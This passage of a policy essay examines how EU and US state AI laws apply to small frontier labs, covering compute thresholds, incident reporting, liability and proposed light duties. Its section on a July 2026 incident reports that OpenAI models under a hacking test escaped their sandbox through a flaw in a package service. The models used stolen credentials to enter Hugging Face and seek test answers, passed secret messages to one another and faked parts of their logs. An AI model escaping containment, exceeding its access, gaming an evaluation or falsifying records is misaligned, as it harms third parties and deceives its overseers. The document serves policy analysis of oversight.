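Being small or releasing models openly does not exempt a lab from the main duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, free, open-source models are exempt from the code's documentation requirements only if they pose no systemic risk. Smaller companies that sign the code can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but they must still address the risks. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million, so a lab with 100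 people, little revenue and $2 billion in the bank can qualify.

The safety chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. That was a fair guess when only giant companies could train a model with 10²⁵ operations, but it looks low now that a run of that size costs perhaps $15 million to $25 million. Some of the code's procedures may be burdensome for a lab with three safety staff.

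The Commission has much more power than the American states do. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a lab with no product and no turnover can be fined. To keep an open-weight model from spreading, though, the Commission would have to act before the release.

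A lab may reasonably struggle to work out its obligations. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) told AI companies in September that new guidelines and a package of simplifications were still changing the rules, and that many important issues remained unclear.

### Six cases

| Case | EU systemic-risk duties | State duties of every frontier developer | State duties of a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
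| Inkling, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations | Apparently yes | No | No |
| Inkling 2 Small, about 0.5 × 10²⁵ plus reinforcement learning | Unclear | Very probably not | No |
| Reflection's Beam, perhaps 1–2 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Very probably not | No |
| An unreleased SSI model above 10²⁶ | Not while it stays in the lab | Yes, apart from those triggered by a release | No |
| A small lab's published model above 10²⁶ | Yes, if it reaches the EU market | Yes | No |
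| The same lab after a year with $600 million in revenue | Yes, if it reaches the EU market | Yes | Yes |

The figure for Inkling 2 Small assumes that Thinking Machines trained it on as many tokens as Inkling, which gives 6 × 17 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴. On that assumption, its pretraining used less than half the compute set by the EU threshold, which Inkling crosses despite being the weaker model. Inkling 2 Small could cross the threshold only if its reinforcement learning, whose size is unknown, added enough compute.

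Beam's figure is even rougher. If Reflection used 4,000 chips for 60 days at the efficiency assumed for Inkling, it could have done about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations with older chips or 1.9 × 10²⁵ with newer ones. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time would have taken more than 20,000 of the newer chips, while the published estimate is several thousand.

In the state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to somebody outside the company. If SSI trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and only its own staff used it, the company would have to report a critical safety incident, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. It wouldn't have to publish anything or send the state its risk assessments. The laws require reports on internal use every three months, but only from companies with large revenues, which SSI won't have because it has decided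 to sell nothing until it builds superintelligence.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations also misses many models from leading companies. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train. A company that trains one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer from then on, but it must produce a transparency report only for models above the threshold.

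### Why OpenAI didn't have to report a break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where Reflection and Thinking Machines publish their weights. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking, so that it could measure how well they did it. The test ran in a closed environment connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face and look for the test's answers. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

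California had a law on serious AI incidents, and OpenAI plainly met its size tests. Yet a state homeland security official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
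- A catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The fourth category, which concerns deceiving the developer, comes closest to applying because the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, suggesting that it expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. The harder requirement to meet was probably showing that the deception had materially raised the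 risk of a catastrophe.

Legislators left this gap partly on purpose. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, before the bill passed they limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible aim, but a group of AI agents breaking into another company on their own initiative is far from an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

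An incident law is much less useful if it requires reports only after an injury, because a near miss gives people a chance to fix a problem before it kills somebody. American aviation rules require airlines to report certain failures, such as a flight control malfunction, even when everyone lands safely. Under SB 53, if thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the lab wouldn't have to tell the state until someone was injured.

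A small lab would have to report even less. If Thinking Machines' model Inkling had broken into Hugging Face, SB 53 would not have required the company to report it, however many people were hurt, because Inkling is below the law's threshold. The law only encourages reports about such models.

A better definition would list events instead of injuries. A lab would have to report if its model entered somebody else's computers without permission or disabled the lab's monitoring, or if anyone stole unreleased weights. Models under test do strange things every day, so labs might then send the state a lot of trivial reports. Limiting the list to events that reach beyond the lab or defeat its safeguards would exclude most of these.

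The public learned the details only because OpenAI published some of them and let outsiders investigate on its terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study just 18 days, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

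OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026).

### Laws that apply at any size

Some older laws apply regardless of a lab's revenue or computing power. The RAISE Act, SB 53 and the Illinois act leave them intact.

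**Consumer protection** law forbids companies to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue a lab that claimed to have run biology tests it had skipped. Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue, which gives them more access than almost any other outsider discussed so far. But it is hard to bring a deception case against a lab that says nothing about its tests.

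California has used its general powers where SB 53 fell short. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the state sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It could bring a similar case against a lab of any size.

Criminal law fits less well, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally gain unauthorised access to a computer, and OpenAI's staff hadn't told the models to attack anyone. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face this way, it would probably have been a crime under the act.

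**Negligence** law lets people sue over harm that somebody's carelessness caused. American judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant was careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a lab could spend $300,000 on a test that lowers the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one in 10,000. P × L is then $500,000, so the lab should run the test. The formula makes no allowance for the size of the company.

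A lab also can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the formula, ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be liable for lacking radios even though most of the industry didn't have them. Published safety frameworks help victims because they show which precautions other developers consider practical.

The victim still has to show that the lab, and not just a criminal, caused the harm. Courts also rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses. If an attack locked a hospital's computers, an injured patient would have a stronger claim than the hospital would for its lost income.

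Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

**Product liability** can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, but that case concerned a finished app, not a downloadable file of weights.

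The law is clearer in Europe, where a new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free, open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A university would probably qualify for the exemption, but a lab that publishes weights to attract customers for a paid service might not. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so again the patient could sue but the hospital couldn't.

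All these laws apply mainly after harm has occurred, and they don't fully deter a lab that couldn't pay the damages. One proposal in the Illinois General Assembly would weaken them further. Developers of frontier models wouldn't be liable for critical harms they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. The proposal covers models above 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in computing costs. A smaller lab whose models fell below both thresholds would get no protection, so it could be liable where a larger developer was not.

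### The White House accord and the threat to state laws

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps could be valuable, but they aren't legal duties, and none of the six is a small frontier lab. Nothing suggests that Nvidia's promise extends to the small labs it has invested in.

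Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. A president can't repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge one in court, withhold some federal money or ask Congress to override it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws.

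A single national rule has a good case behind it, because a lab with one lawyer would find one incident form easier than three with different deadlines. The state laws partly allow for this, since each lets officials accept a federal reporting system that is at least as strict. Illinois also requires that system to include independent audits. Wiener has suggested SB 53 as a national standard.

A federal override of the state laws would endanger oversight if it put little in their place. The largest companies would still have their promises to the White House and many people watching them. Small labs have made no such promises, and they would escape the state duties that are about to apply to them as they grow. The August exemption already spares American open-weight models a federal security review.

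### What should bring a lab under the law

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can check it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They explain that SB 53 is meant to give governments evidence about AI's risks while policymakers are still unsure what to do. This is a strong reason to cover small labs, at least lightly, because a state that hears only from the biggest companies will learn little about open-weight releases.

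| Trigger | Would it cover Inkling? | Would it cover SSI? | Can a lab tell before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Apparently | Yes, once it starts a run that big | Yes |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |
| More than $100 million spent on training | Not for its pretraining alone | Probably | Mostly |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Only if the tests found it | Only if the law covers unreleased models | No |
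| Number of users | Unclear, since nobody can count users of downloaded copies | No | No |

Revenue is the weakest guide to danger. It is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and auditors, except among AI labs, where one like SSI can be rich without selling anything. It also lags, so a lab whose revenue passed $500 million in February would not become a large developer until the following January, and could release several models in between.

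*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, considered thresholds based on a developer's general size undesirable, since a small company can build a model with very large effects. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message, writing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. The law he signed a year later nevertheless reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

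A test based on **spending on research** would cover labs that live on investors' money. New York's legislature first chose a similar test. The original RAISE Act covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, and distillation is one of the main ways followers catch up. The state then replaced its test for large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

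Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law cover companies based on their total yearly spending on AI research, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. That would avoid arguments about which training run counts. But outsiders can't easily check a private company's accounts, and a lab that gets its chips from an investor on special terms could plausibly report any of several figures.

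**Training compute** best meets California's criteria. A lab knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and a cloud company's records can confirm the amount. But training compute can rank models in the wrong order, as the two Inkling models show. Lawmakers would also have to lower the threshold every few years as training methods improve.

People care about what a model can do, but a law can't easily start with measured capability. Nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone has tested it, and a lab that wants to avoid regulation could test its model poorly. The EU AI Act therefore uses both compute and capability. It presumes that a model trained with enough compute poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and the act also lists benchmark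 results and the number of users.

Laws that apply only above a certain **number of users** help with harms that grow with popularity, such as bad medical advice, but they apply too late for a pathogen, which one user could make.

A reasonable law could require any lab that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations to run a short set of agreed tests and report the results. The lab would need a full framework, an audit or a waiting period only if the model did well on dangerous tasks. Revenue could still be useful for setting fees.

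### The case for exempting small firms

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It had good reasons to, since much of the cost of following a rule is the same whatever a company's size. If a safety framework, the paperwork and the lawyers cost $1.2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.012% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend 6% of its money. Large companies can also handle complicated rules more easily than their challengers, and they have lobbyists to influence what the rules say.

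Competition matters for safety as well as for prices. If only four or five companies can train the best models, their leaders and the governments that influence them will have a great deal of power over everyone else. Small labs give customers an alternative, and those that publish weights let universities study models they could never afford to build. If a rule drove Reflection or Thinking Machines out of business, developers who want a strong open model would have mostly Chinese ones to choose from. Exempting a lab that is a year behind the frontier may also add little risk.

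These arguments are strong against licences, long approval procedures and anything else that could keep a new company from starting. They are weaker against requiring labs to report incidents. These labs aren't poor. A small lab also does less to reduce the concentration of power than its size suggests if one founder controls it and it depends on Nvidia for both chips and money. A disaster caused by an exempt lab would probably lead to hasty rules that small companies would find much harder to comply with.

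In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. No public evidence shows that Inkling poses such a risk, but that evidence is mostly the lab's own summary, and the law gives nobody the right to ask for more.

Two light duties would meet most of the objections. A lab of any size above the compute threshold would report serious incidents, using a definition that includes near misses. It would also publish a summary of its safety tests, perhaps two pages long, covering:

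- which dangerous-capability tests it ran, on which version, and with what scores
- the results after someone had trained the model to stop refusing
- which important tests nobody ran, and why

A lab that had done the tests could write this in a week. At $400,000 per person per year, that is about $8,000 of one employee's time. The lab could leave out the test questions and anything that would help an attacker.

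The summary's timing would have to differ from that of the report under SB 53. That law lets a developer publish its report when it releases the model, which is fine for a chatbot that the company can switch off. A developer releasing open weights should publish the summary at least two weeks before the weights, while an investor, an employee or an attorney general can still object. A lab like SSI would send its summary to the state in confidence when its staff started using a much stronger model.

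The duties would also need a penalty, which small frontier developers' current duties lack. A fixed fine of $1 million would be 5% of the money raised by a startup with $20 million, but only 0.05% of the $2 billion Thinking Machines raised in 2025. A fine of up to 0.5% of the money a lab has raised could reach $100,000 for the startup and $10 million for Thinking Machines.

Founders could still publish whatever they liked under such a law, but a false summary would be evidence of deception, and an honest one disclosing that the lab had skipped a biology test would help an injured person prove negligence. Founders would then have a practical reason to run the test, even if nobody on the board could require it.
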